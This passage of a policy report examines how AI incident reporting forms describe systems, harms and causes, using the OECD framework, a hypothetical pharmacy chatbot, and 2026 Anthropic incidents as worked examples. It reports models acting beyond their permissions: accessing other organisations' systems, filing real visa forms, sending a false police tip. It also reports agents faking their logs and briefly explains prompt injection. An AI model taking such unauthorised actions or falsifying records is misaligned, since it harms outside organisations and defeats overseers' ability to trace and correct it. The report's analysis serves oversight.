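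In this dimension, the OECD answers "Yes" to the question of whether the credit scorer consists of one model or several interlinked models. The question's wording allows this answer even though it doesn't show which is true. A menu with "one", "several" and "unknown" would have prevented this.

Task and Output covers what the system does and how far it can act on its own results. It helps an analyst ask what the system could do before a person stopped it. The framework has seven tasks:

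- recognition, such as identifying a face
- event detection, such as spotting a fraudulent payment
- forecasting
- personalisation, such as recommending films
- interaction support, which includes chatbots
- goal-driven optimisation, such as planning delivery routes
- reasoning with knowledge structures, such as working through legal rules

The credit scorer performs forecasting and reasoning. The OECD also records whether a system combines several tasks, because combined systems are harder to test and may cause problems that no single task would cause alone.

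The OECD warns that objective and consistent information may be hard to find for 13 of the 37 criteria, a judgement based partly on a trial survey. Eleven of these are in the three more technical dimensions. An incident form that copied the whole framework would therefore get many blank or guessed answers in the fields engineers care about most.

### The four autonomy levels

The OECD's autonomy levels come from a typology first developed in aviation. They can be illustrated with software that detects suspicious payments and can freeze a bank account:

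- With no-action autonomy, or "human support", the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it at will. The software flags a payment and a clerk decides what to do.
- With low-action autonomy, or "human-in-the-loop", the system acts if a person agrees. It proposes a freeze and carries it out once the clerk approves.
- With medium-action autonomy, or "human-on-the-loop", the system acts unless a person vetoes the action. It announces a freeze, and the clerk can cancel it.
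- With high-action autonomy, or "human-out-of-the-loop", the system acts without human involvement. It freezes the account by itself.

Each deployment has its own level, since the same software can run at any of the four. The OECD rated the credit scorer as low, but a bank that automatically refused everyone below a certain score would be using it at the high level.

A system's autonomy level also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. DoseDesk only answers questions, so it has no-action autonomy, but two children still ended up in hospital because their parents trusted its wrong answers. The levels record whether a person had the formal power to intervene, but not whether they had the time or knowledge to do it. The software would be at the medium level whether a clerk had two seconds or two days to cancel a freeze. The field is still valuable for comparing similar systems. If they cause as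 much harm with human approval as without it, the approval step is probably not working.

### A full description without a name

The OECD's description of the credit scorer covers all 37 criteria without naming a bank, product, developer or version, and none of the criteria requires a name. This made sense for a framework meant to help policymakers think about kinds of system, but two reports with identical classifications could concern unrelated products.

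General-purpose models are even harder to classify. When the OECD classified GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, it had to choose one use and picked creative writing. It added that an application giving medical advice with the same model would need different treatment. After its trials, the OECD concluded that the framework works best for specific applications. Larch 3 therefore has no single classification. DoseDesk and a novel-writing tool built on Larch 3 would be classified differently, and only the model's name would connect them.

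The framework also leaves out safeguards and corporate governance, which the OECD assigned to separate work. A description made with it would not show whether DoseDesk had a filter to block questions about children's doses. The OECD intended others to extend the list for their own fields. The UK's medicines regulator and its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence have adapted it to help them sort new health technologies for assessment.

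### How 88 candidate criteria became 29

The 88 candidates for the common reporting framework came from the classification framework, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incidents monitor and its Global Portal on Product Recalls, which collects recall notices from 47 jurisdictions. Perset and colleagues grouped them under the classification framework's five dimensions and three new headings, for basic facts about the incident, details of the harm and other information.

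They then kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as the country, the sector and the people affected. They called these "recurrent" and treated them as a common minimum. They also added 19 "complementary" criteria for important details that the recurrent ones did not cover, including technical information about the system.

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
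|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People and Planet | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic Context | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Data and Input | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI Model | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Task and Output | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 29 | 7 |

The rule for recurrent criteria favoured facts that non-specialists can observe. Recall notices for products such as toasters do not need to cover training data, and the incidents monitor depends on press reports, which seldom describe a model's design. A technical criterion could therefore rarely appear in more than two of the four sources, even if it would be useful to an investigator. Three of the sources are also the OECD's own, so a criterion could count as recurrent even if no outside organisation had used it. Perset and colleagues partly corrected for the bias against technical criteria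 with the complementary criteria, but they kept only four of the 25 candidates on data and models.

Those four are also less informative than their headings suggest. Two are checkboxes for whether the incident was "linked to" the training data or the model, each with a short space to explain how. The third is a checkbox for the interaction of several AI systems, and the fourth covers usage rights, such as whether the software is open source. A reporter can tick the model box to record a suspected cause without naming the model. An empty model box could mean that the reporter ruled the model out, did not know or skipped the question.

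### Testing the mandatory fields

The seven mandatory criteria are:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to the incident, for example as its direct cause
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material, such as a document or link
- the severity of the incident
- the type of harm

The fields for the system's name and version, its developer or deployer, its task, its autonomy level, the model, the training data, the date and the country are all optional.

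A parent could complete a valid report about DoseDesk without naming it. The title is "Wrong dose from chatbot", and the description says that a pharmacy's assistant recommended an adult dose for a child. The parent selects "direct cause", "affected stakeholder", "incident" and "physical" from the menus, gives contact details and uploads a photograph of the medicine bottle. An official would understand what happened but would not know which product gave the advice, who supplied the product, or where and when it happened. A search for reports about DoseDesk would miss this one.

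Perset and colleagues made most fields optional to keep reporting simple and open to anyone. This makes sense, because a person refused a loan may never learn that software scored the application, let alone which software. If the form required a product name, some people would give up and others would enter a vague answer such as "the bank's computer", which is worse for matching than a blank field.

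Those arguments are much weaker when the reporter is the company that built the system. The framework already requires submitters to state their relation to the incident, and one option is that they work for the organisation that developed or provided the system. An online form could use this answer to decide which other fields to require. A supplier would have to give the product's name, version and underlying model, while a parent could choose "unknown". The framework allows this, since Perset and colleagues expected some authorities to make more fields mandatory. However, if each authority chooses different fields, compliant reports may still have only the original seven in common.

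### What other forms can match

The EU has one form for each of its two reporting duties. The Commission published a draft form for high-risk systems in September 2025 and was seeking alignment with the OECD's reporting framework (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). On 4 November, it published a form for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The fields in this second form reflect what developers agree to report under Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for these models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

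Researchers have proposed other designs. *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists components based on existing AI databases and reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD, EU and CSET approaches, then wrote their own form, which they presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2026.

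The table compares how four of these designs describe the system. The entries for the EU draft come from the form's system section, as reproduced in *Reporting Template* (2025).

| Information | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | EU draft for high-risk systems | Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and version | One optional text field | Separate fields for name, software version and firmware version | In an attached system card | No separate field |
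| Underlying AI model | No name field | No clear field | In an attached model card | Name and version, marked with an asterisk |
| Registration or serial number | None | EU database number; serial, batch and catalogue numbers | None | None |
| Purpose or task | Optional menu of tasks | Text on intended purpose | Goals and purpose | Menu of intended uses; text on actual use |
| Sector | Optional international menu | None | Yes | Partly, through the menu of uses |
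| Autonomy | Optional menu of four levels | None | No separate element | Text |
| Safeguards before the incident | None | None | Yes | Text |
| Other AI systems involved | Checkbox and short text | None | No separate element | Text, and a repeatable block for each system |

The EU draft is the best of these for identifying a product. Two authorities that receive the same database number can tell that their reports concern the same system, even if one report spells its name differently, and the version fields could show that all the failures began after an update. But only systems registered in the EU's database have such a number, and an authority outside the EU may never see it. Serial and batch numbers suit a surgical robot better than a chat assistant on a website.

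Recognising the underlying model is harder. The "Model" field in the EU draft sits next to the catalogue number, so it probably means a product model, as with a washing machine, rather than the underlying AI model. One supplier might enter "DoseDesk Pro" and another "Larch 3". The form by Sidhu and colleagues includes the model's name and version under the heading "Implicated System(s)" but has no separate field for the product. A pharmacy chain would probably enter "DoseDesk" there, while the model's developer would enter "Larch 3".

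Dixon and Frase propose that companies attach their technical documentation to incident reports. A system card describes a complete system, a model card describes a model and its evaluation, and a datasheet describes the training data. If the suppliers of two products attached the same model card, an official could see that both products depended on Larch 3. Dixon and Frase compare these documents to nutrition labels and want them standardised, because they are hard to compare when each company organises them differently. A model card also normally describes a model as its developer released it, but an incident may depend on a setting that someone changed earlier the same day.

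Reports on the EU form for general-purpose models come from the model's developer, who can identify the model but may not know every product that contains it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the obligations under Commitment 9 apply throughout a model's lifecycle, so the developer may have to report even when no product exists. The draft form for high-risk systems has a field for other authorities that have already received a report and the law that applied. An official can use this field to work out where to look for a matching file, but only if DoseDesk's supplier knows that Larch's developer has also reported.

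This gap weakens the early warning that the EU wants from Article 73. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) expects authorities to identify harmful patterns from the reports. A fault in Larch 3 that surfaced in five products with different names would be such a pattern, but without a clear field for the underlying model, officials would have to find it by reading the descriptions or asking the suppliers.

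The OECD's menus work best for grouping systems by their use. Its list of industries is an international standard that economists also use, so analysts can compare incidents with figures on employment or output. The list of tasks is less stable, with seven tasks in the 2022 framework and eight in the 2025 one. The OECD first treated content generation as a combination of other tasks but later made it a separate task, and it replaced personalisation with "organisation/recommenders". Anyone who combines data from the two frameworks needs a crosswalk, a table that translates one set of categories into the other.

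Sidhu and colleagues' form has a menu of intended uses that mixes sectors with tasks. "Financial services" and "medical diagnosis" appear beside "conversational AI", so one person might classify DoseDesk by its subject and another by its format. Unlike the OECD's form, theirs also has a useful separate field for actual use. An analyst could compare the two answers to distinguish a medical assistant that failed at its intended use from an email-writing tool that someone asked about medicines.

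None of these forms would reliably connect the two pharmacy reports, because only the supplier of DoseDesk can be expected to know both names. A form that asks for both names would help little unless the supplier also files a report or answers a follow-up question.

### What AI agents add

Incident reports need to describe agents in more detail, because an agent's behaviour depends on parts that can change while the product's name and version stay the same. Suppose DoseDesk becomes an agent that can reorder prescriptions, and it orders the wrong medicine for 30 customers.

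*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a method for investigating such events. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, the method draws on research into human error and sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include the training data and how the model learned. Larch 3 may have learned from an outdated list of medicines. Contextual factors include tool access and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A customer may have uploaded a document containing such instructions. Cognitive errors include misinterpreting a request, and the agent may have misunderstood "the same as last time".

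All three explanations fit the same 30 wrong orders. To choose between them, investigators need activity logs and information about the system. Ezell and colleagues specify which records help establish whether each factor applies.

The investigators first need the model and its exact version, since a supplier may replace Larch 3 with a newer release overnight. They also need the instructions the supplier gave the agent, because a new sentence about saving customers' time could have led it to stop asking for confirmation. They need a list of its tools, such as the pharmacy's ordering software, and of its permissions, which determine what it may do with each tool. Two agents may use the same ordering software, but only one may be able to place an order without approval. If the agent has a memory of earlier sessions, the investigators need the relevant entries too, because a wrong note from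 March could cause a wrong order in June. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not keep enough information to trace an incident.

Safeguards need similar detail. Knowing that a safety filter checked the agent's messages but not its orders, or that an employee had switched it off, would help another company more than knowing only that the system had one. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies keep a time-stamped record of changes to models, safeguards and tool access. A company could then describe the agent as it was on the day of the incident, even if engineers have since changed it.

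The OECD's single field for the maximum autonomy level is less informative for agents. An agent might read files freely, send messages unless someone objects, and make payments only with approval. Its maximum level would be high even if the harm came from a payment that an employee had approved. A report should also give the level that applied to the harmful action. If the agent bypassed a required approval, the report should say so, because the agent's actual autonomy level differed from the intended one.

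When several systems contribute to an incident, Sidhu and colleagues would repeat the system fields for each one and mark the main one. This works for two or three systems, but it is impractical for an event like the Hugging Face breach, where the fields would have to be filled in 700 times. A more practical unit is the configuration, meaning a combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. If 600 agents shared one configuration and 100 shared another, two entries with a count for each would be enough. Reporters would also need to describe how the agents communicated, since one agent can pass a mistake to another as an instruction.

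Activity logs can show the order of events, including what the agent read, which tools it used and what happened next. They are too long for a report form, and those from a pharmacy would contain customers' medical questions. Removing names does not fully protect customers' privacy, because attackers have recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data in research cited by Sidhu and colleagues. The report could instead state which logs exist, who holds them and when they are due for deletion, so that an investigator can ask for them in time. Companies should also store logs where the agent cannot alter them, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend making any tampering detectable. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their logs.

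Logs will not always be enough to identify the model. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to attribute activity or output after it has left the developer's control. NVIDIA, for example, embeds watermarks that identify text or images as output from its models. Companies may do more internally than their published policies describe, but for now a victim who has only an agent's output will often be unable to tell which model produced it.

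### A minimum set of system fields

The minimum set below is original to this report and draws on these forms and on the information that investigators of agents need. No government or standards body has adopted it. Each field is there because it makes a particular comparison possible.

| Field | Form of answer | Comparison it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Product name, version and any registration number | Text, with the version in its own field | Reports about the same product, before and after an update |
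| Underlying model, its developer and its version | Text, repeated for each model | Different products that share a model |
| Provider and deployer | Two separate fields | One product in the hands of different organisations |
| Release status | Menu: in testing, internal use, on the market, withdrawn | Failures in testing and failures in public use |
| Intended purpose and actual use | Two short text fields | Failures in normal use and failures in unplanned use |
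| Task | Menu based on the OECD's 2025 list | Systems that do the same thing in different sectors |
| Sector | International industry menu | Systems that do different things in the same sector |
| Autonomy | The OECD's four levels, for the system's maximum and for the harmful action | Similar actions with and without human approval |
| Tools and permissions | Menu, such as reading files, sending messages, making payments and running code | Agents with and without a particular power |
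| Safeguards | Menu of types, each marked as worked, failed, switched off or absent | The same safeguard in different products |
| Other AI systems involved | Number of configurations, and a link to the entry for each | Failures of one system and failures that spread between systems |
| Logs | Whether they exist, who holds them and until when | Cases that investigators can still reconstruct and cases they cannot |

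Every field should accept "unknown" as an answer. Sidhu and colleagues already let reporters mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown, and reporters could have the same options for the name of a model. A parent might see only the questions about the product, the pharmacy and what the assistant was doing, while suppliers and developers would see all twelve questions. Dixon and Frase similarly suggest a shorter form for the public, covering the incident, the AI system and the circumstances.

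The set leaves out the model's architecture, the size of its training data and its release date. These can matter a great deal to an investigation, but an official who knows the exact model and version can look them up or ask the developer later. The agent's permissions at the time of the incident may be impossible to reconstruct after a month of updates, so a form with limited space should give priority to details like these.

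The pharmacy chain would enter DoseDesk 2.1 in these fields and mark the model as unknown. The developer would enter Larch 3 and mark the product as unknown if it could not identify it. Their reports would still share a sector, a task and an approximate date, which would suggest a connection but not prove one, since many pharmacies use chat assistants. The authority in country A could then ask DoseDesk's supplier which model the product was using that week. Once the supplier answered "Larch 3", a search for that name would find both reports.

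## Recording harm, causes and what is not yet known

Once the officials know that DoseDesk was running on Larch 3, they still have to record what happened to the children and why the assistant recommended an adult dose. Researchers have built harm taxonomies, which sort incidents by consequences such as injury or financial loss, and separate cause taxonomies, which sort them by what went wrong, such as faulty training data or a user's mistake.

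The same harm can have different causes. One child might receive a wrong dose because Larch 3 learned from an outdated leaflet, and another because a parent typed the wrong age. A health regulator would count two injuries, but correcting the leaflet would prevent only one of them. A single cause can also lead to different harms. The outdated leaflet might make one child ill and leave another family with a medicine they cannot use.

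### Sorting by harm and by cause

The AI Incident Database hosts taxonomies of both kinds. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) review the two most prominent, which some of the team helped create: CSET's harm framework and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy.

CSET's framework separates tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a breach of privacy. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. DoseDesk could produce all four combinations:

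| | Has occurred | May yet occur |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible | Two children go to hospital | Customers of other pharmacies could get the same wrong dose |
| Intangible | The assistant shows one customer's medical question to another | Anyone who guesses a web address could read the stored questions, but nobody has |

Coders then choose a category, such as harm to physical health, financial loss or a human rights violation. Perset and colleagues counted 70 criteria in the full version in the database, including details of the system, sector, places and dates, compared with 18 in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy.

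Intangible harm is especially difficult to code. CSET considers it inherently hard to assess, and some of it cannot be seen in any single case. A recommendation algorithm might reinforce inequality among thousands of people, none of whom could point to a specific injury. The database accepts such cases, but Paeth and colleagues describe them as perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare.

Coders who use the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy label each goal, method and failure "known" or "potential". For DoseDesk, a coder could enter "answering questions" and "language model" as known, and "outdated training data" as potential. Coders need the "potential" label because they usually work from press reports, which seldom explain technical faults. An expert can use the label to record a likely explanation without presenting it as established.

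The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks, is much simpler. It has three questions, each with "other" as a possible answer:

- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause the harm?
- Intent: was the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal, or an unexpected one?
- Timing: did it happen before or after deployment?

The wrong dose would be classified as "AI, unintentional, after deployment". So would most other wrong answers from chatbots, which makes the taxonomy useful for broad comparisons but of little help to an engineer. Sidhu and colleagues point out that its designers meant it for classifying risks, and that the MIT tracker later applied it to incidents. The repository has a separate taxonomy of harms, with seven domains and 24 subdomains.

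### Severity and blame on the OECD form

The OECD's common reporting framework has one mandatory field for severity. Its options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". Perset and Aranda define a disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

These options combine whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been, which CSET's framework treats as separate questions. An analyst who numbered the levels from one to five would rank a fault that nearly poisoned a city's water (a serious hazard) below chatbot advice that gave someone a mild rash (an incident). Reporters can also select more than one level. Someone who ticked both "incident" and "serious hazard" might mean that the event did a little harm and could have done much more, or might have been unsure. Separate fields for actual and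 possible severity would remove the ambiguity.

The framework's main field on causes concerns how the AI system relates to the incident. Perset and colleagues offer six options besides "other", and reporters can select all that apply:

- Direct cause: the system's malfunction or wrong output was the main reason for the incident.
- Contributing factor: the system played a secondary role.
- Failure to act: the system missed a problem it should have handled, as when a fraud detector overlooks a suspicious payment.
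- Overreliance and intentional misuse: a user trusted the system too much or abused it.
- Human error: a developer, operator or user made a mistake.
- Failure to comply with legal frameworks: the system worked as intended but broke the law.

The last three options mix causes with blame. The example of overreliance is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnosis tool, but "direct cause" also fits because the tool's output was wrong. The example of a developer's error is a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data. The model then makes incorrect predictions, so "direct cause" fits here too. In both examples, the choice of label depends partly on who should have prevented the harm.

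DoseDesk's supplier could therefore select "overreliance", arguing that the parents should have read the packet, and the parents could select "direct cause". Both answers would follow the form's instructions. An analyst might later conclude that there were two incidents, one caused by careless users and the other by a faulty product, although both reports were about the same wrong dose.

It is also odd to put overreliance and intentional misuse in one category, because this groups a parent who believed a pharmacy's AI assistant with someone who uses facial recognition to follow people without their consent. Few members of the public could judge legal compliance, and a company's lawyers might advise against ticking the box before a court has ruled.

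A better form would have fields for what the system did, what the people involved did, and whether any court or regulator had found a breach. The supplier and the parents could then agree that the assistant recommended an adult dose, that a parent gave it, and that no court or regulator had yet ruled. They could still disagree about who was to blame, but that would not change the data.

### One taxonomy or several

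The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, none of them official, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement. They argue that conflicting definitions of a reportable incident cause trouble because companies' legal duties depend on them, but that researchers can apply several taxonomies to the same record, using each to answer a different question.

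A single required taxonomy could also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of one based on technical methods and designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Anyone classifying incidents with it now would have to put most of them under "other". An authority that had required it could either keep nearly useless categories or revise them and lose the ability to compare new reports with old ones.

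The strongest argument for a single taxonomy is coverage. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents, but Paeth and colleagues report that coders had applied CSET's taxonomy to only 214 of them and Goals, Methods and Failures to 188, less than 30% in each case. A researcher who wanted to know which technical faults led to which harms needed incidents coded under both taxonomies. There were at most 188 of these, and possibly far fewer, because the two sets did not have to overlap. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues still found no taxonomy that covered the whole database.

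This argument has weakened because language models can now do much of the coding, as they do for the MIT tracker. But authorities still need everyone to answer some questions in the same form, since a death and a financial loss can lead to different deadlines and inspectors.

It is probably best to require one short set of harm categories and leave the classification of causes open. Categories such as death, injury and financial loss will still make sense in 20 years, and the person reporting can often observe them. Technical causes change with the technology, and finding them takes an investigation. Leaving their classification open could let researchers apply as many cause taxonomies as they find useful.

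Either arrangement works better if reports share the same system fields, because coders can then reclassify old records. Suppose that in 2028 researchers create a category for agents that leave a practice website and act on the real one. A coder could decide whether an incident from 2026 belongs in that category if the report lists the system's release status, tools and permissions and describes what the system did, but not if it contains only the label "human error".

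Shared fields also let researchers combine taxonomies. For example, a researcher could select every agent with permission to make payments, then look up the harms under CSET's categories and the faults under the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy.

### Reporting in stages

People who report an incident early usually know what happened but not yet why. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. A customer or shop assistant can describe a wrong answer but has no access to the model that produced it. If a form required a cause immediately, the reporter would have to guess or delay the report.

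Reporting in stages avoids both problems. The pharmacy chain's initial report would contain observable facts: the date, the assistant's answer, the two children in hospital and the chain's decision to switch DoseDesk off. A follow-up might add that the product was running on Larch 3 and that three more children had fallen ill. The final report would give the causes, the total harm and the repairs.

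All these reports need the same incident number, or a database could count one event three times. The OECD's framework has no field for such a number and no way to show whether a report is initial or final. But the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor assigns an ID to each event, so the two would be easy to link. The database should also keep earlier versions of each report, so people can see what an authority knew when it made a decision.

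Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 show how the number of known incidents can change between reports. On 30 July the company described three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth, which had happened in January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, a research non-profit.

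Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A database that held only the July report would therefore be missing one incident, though not because the company was dishonest.

The follow-up also explained the causes in more detail. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic identified two recurring problems in the models' behaviour too. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. An initial report might have listed only the configuration error, which would have suggested that better network settings were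 enough to fix the problem.

Each answer in a staged report needs a label showing how certain it is. Sidhu and colleagues' labels (known, estimated and unknown) would work for most fields. For causes, "potential" is better than "estimated", since an investigator may have several possible explanations that cannot be averaged.

The labels matter most when an incident has no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues explain that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The end of the harm is equally hard to date, since many children went into foster care. If a form required exact dates, reporters would invent them. The OECD's field for the "date of first known occurrence" works well for the start date because reporters can fill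 it in truthfully and correct it later, but the form has no field for the end date.

### Menus, free text and confidential details

Analysts can count answers chosen from a menu, but a menu covers only the possibilities its designer foresaw. Free text can hold the unexpected detail that explains an incident. The short explanations that accompany the OECD's checkboxes suit a simple fact better than a chain of events, such as when a test page fails, an agent looks for another and nobody has blocked the real website.

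Designers of reporting forms can rely on free text more than they used to, because language models make it much easier to sort. Menus are still better for facts that a reporter knows but may not think to mention, such as whether the system was being tested. Someone coding the report later cannot recover such a fact if the description omits it. Causes belong mainly in free text, at least in an initial report, where a menu would encourage people to choose an explanation too early.

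Sidhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of context that investigators need. Technical context includes an agent's actions and changes to its permissions, while organisational context includes design decisions, documented safeguards and the people who approved them. Technical logs can expose users' private conversations, and organisational records can reveal trade secrets or show who ignored a warning. A company therefore has both good and bad reasons to keep its organisational records confidential.

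A workable compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The public record could state that DoseDesk's supplier changed the assistant's instructions the day before the incident. The authority could see the instructions themselves, and a small group of investigators could read the customers' conversations under supervision. The public version should mark any field it leaves out as "withheld", so that readers don't assume the information is unknown.

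Anthropic's agreement with METR about the four cybersecurity incidents gives an outside investigator this kind of access. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides must agree to an extension. A regulator with legal powers of inspection would not need the company's consent.

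Secrecy can also protect the victims. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic withholds the names of the organisations its models affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gives less detail about each case than it otherwise would. This is reasonable for a public document, but it makes the incidents, including the visa applications, harder to match with other records.

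### Coding the visa applications

A model that Anthropic was testing submitted one application for a non-immigrant US visa in May 2026 and 19 more in August, using the public form on the State Department's website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, attribute these figures to a State Department official, who said the department had processed none of the applications and its systems were never compromised. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the department on 8 October and published its own account the next day.

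That account sorts the company's recent incidents into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as "minimal". Some further details come only from press coverage. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes the model as "non-frontier" and reports that either the practice form failed to load or the model closed it.

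The table has two sets of answers for the main OECD fields. The first is an imagined example of what an Anthropic employee could have written on finding one of the August applications, and the second is based on what was public by mid-October. The certainty labels are not part of the OECD's form.

| OECD field | First day | Mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first known occurrence | August 2026 (known) | May 2026 (known) |
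| Relation to the incident | Direct cause (potential) | Direct cause (known); human error in the test set-up (potential) |
| Severity | Unknown | Hazard (estimated) |
| Harm type | Public interest (potential) | Public interest (potential) |
| Quantification of harm | At least one application; consequences unknown | 20 applications, none processed (known) |
| Affected stakeholder | Government (known) | Government (known) |
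| Breadth of deployment | Other: internal test (known) | Other: internal test (known) |
| Task | Other: filling in web forms (known) | Other: filling in web forms (known) |
| Maximum autonomy level | High (estimated) | High (estimated) |
| Action taken | Unknown | Prevention: no live internet access for agents in internal tests (known) |

Severity is the hardest field to complete. No public evidence shows any harm that the OECD's definition of an incident covers. "Hazard" fits if the event could plausibly have led to such harm, for instance if many more false applications had delayed real travellers. Twenty incomplete forms were arguably too few to count as a hazard, but that would leave "other" as the only option.

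"Incident" is also defensible, because Perset and Aranda's definition of harm includes financial losses, and the cost of staff time at the State Department might qualify. But "hazard" fits the public facts better. The record should change if a later report shows a real cost, or shows that the model used a real person's details.

Reporters must enter a harm type even for a hazard, but the form has no field for whether the harm was actual or possible. Without the added label, "public interest" would look like an established harm. The critical infrastructure field has a similar problem. Its list includes government operations, so a reporter could tick the box and wrongly make the event look like a disruption of public services.

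No field shows that the system was under test. The nearest standard answer under breadth of deployment is "pilot project", but a pilot normally has real users, and this test was not supposed to have any effect outside Anthropic. A release-status field would solve this problem. The test also makes the business function unclear, since the function was research and development for Anthropic but a service to the public for the State Department. Separate entries for the developer and the affected organisation would allow both to be recorded.

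The autonomy level is probably high, since no account mentions a person approving the submissions. But the agent may have had just as much autonomy on the practice form, where it was harmless. The OECD's levels do not cover where the agent was allowed to act, which was the important limit in this case. A reporter would have to explain in free text that the agent was allowed to submit the practice form but not the real one.

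The cause is uncertain because Cross does not specify whether the practice form failed to load or the model closed it. If the form failed to load, a fault in Anthropic's test set-up came first, and "human error" may apply alongside "direct cause". If the model closed the form, its own behaviour explains more of the incident. The transcripts may show which happened, so a first report should list both explanations as potential and state who holds the transcripts.

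The MIT taxonomy also leaves room for disagreement. "AI" is a reasonable answer for the entity, but the intent is less clear. The model was apparently trying to submit a form, but Anthropic did not intend it to submit a real one. The White House's Super Intelligence Force described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, while Anthropic called them "unintended model actions". "Fraudulent" normally implies intent to deceive, which the public facts do not establish. A record could quote and attribute both descriptions without adopting either as the cause.

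Reporting in stages would have helped with the timing. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", although Curi and colleagues point out that it did not specify any penalties. Anthropic could have sent the State Department a few lines in late September with the date and content of one application, then sent the total when it finished its search. The final record could count 20 events or fewer, depending on the unit of counting, but either way it should link the May application to the August ones.

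An incident number would also have made it easier to match reports that withhold details. Anthropic's category of sensitive forms could describe either the visa applications or another of its cases, in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. A researcher with Anthropic's account and a State Department file on 20 strange applications would have to guess that both described the same incident. If both documents carried the same number, the researcher could match them even if Anthropic didn't publicly name the department.

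## Checking that different people classify the same case alike

One person might enter the visa applications in a database as a hazard, and another might enter them as an incident. A shared field produces comparable data only if different coders, given the same facts, usually choose the same answer. Researchers can test this by giving several people the same case and counting how often they agree. The OECD ran such a test on its classification framework before publishing it, and agreement was low on some fields that matter for incident reports, such as the autonomy level.

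### The OECD's 2021 survey

In June 2021 the OECD invited people from government, business, civil society and universities to test a draft of the framework online. It received more than 850 responses, but about 700 people stopped partway. Only 151 fully classified one of the seven systems the OECD had described, and another 18 classified a system of their own choice. The results therefore come from respondents patient enough to finish, who may also have found the questions easier than those who gave up.

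The groups that classified each system varied in size: 51 people for an online shop's recommendation engine, 28 for AlphaGo Zero (a program that plays the board game Go), 26 for the credit scorer, 17 for a voice assistant, 12 for a tool that rates the quality of face photographs, 10 for a tool that predicts drug interactions and 7 for a tool that finds icebergs in satellite images.

The OECD measured "consistency", the share of respondents who gave the same answer about a system, and averaged it across systems. The table shows every consistency figure the OECD published for criteria with two or three possible answers.

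| Criteria | Two possible answers | Three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| People and Planet, Economic Context | Optionality 78%; business model 76%; people affected 74%; effect on critical activities 70% | Risks to human rights 70%; effects on well-being 68%; technical maturity 68%; job displacement 64%; users' AI skills 63% |
| Data and Input, AI Model, Task and Output | Identifiability of personal data 85%; generative or not 80%; source of data 75%; rights in data 72%; data format 66% | Data collection 63%; whether data changes 60%; data structure 60%; scale of data 59%; model type 59%; human involvement 58%; how developers built the model 56%; autonomy level 56%; data quality 52% |

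The OECD concluded that people classified a system's context more consistently than its technical traits. This holds for criteria with three possible answers, where consistency averaged 67% for context and 58% for technical traits. For criteria with two possible answers, both averaged about 75%.

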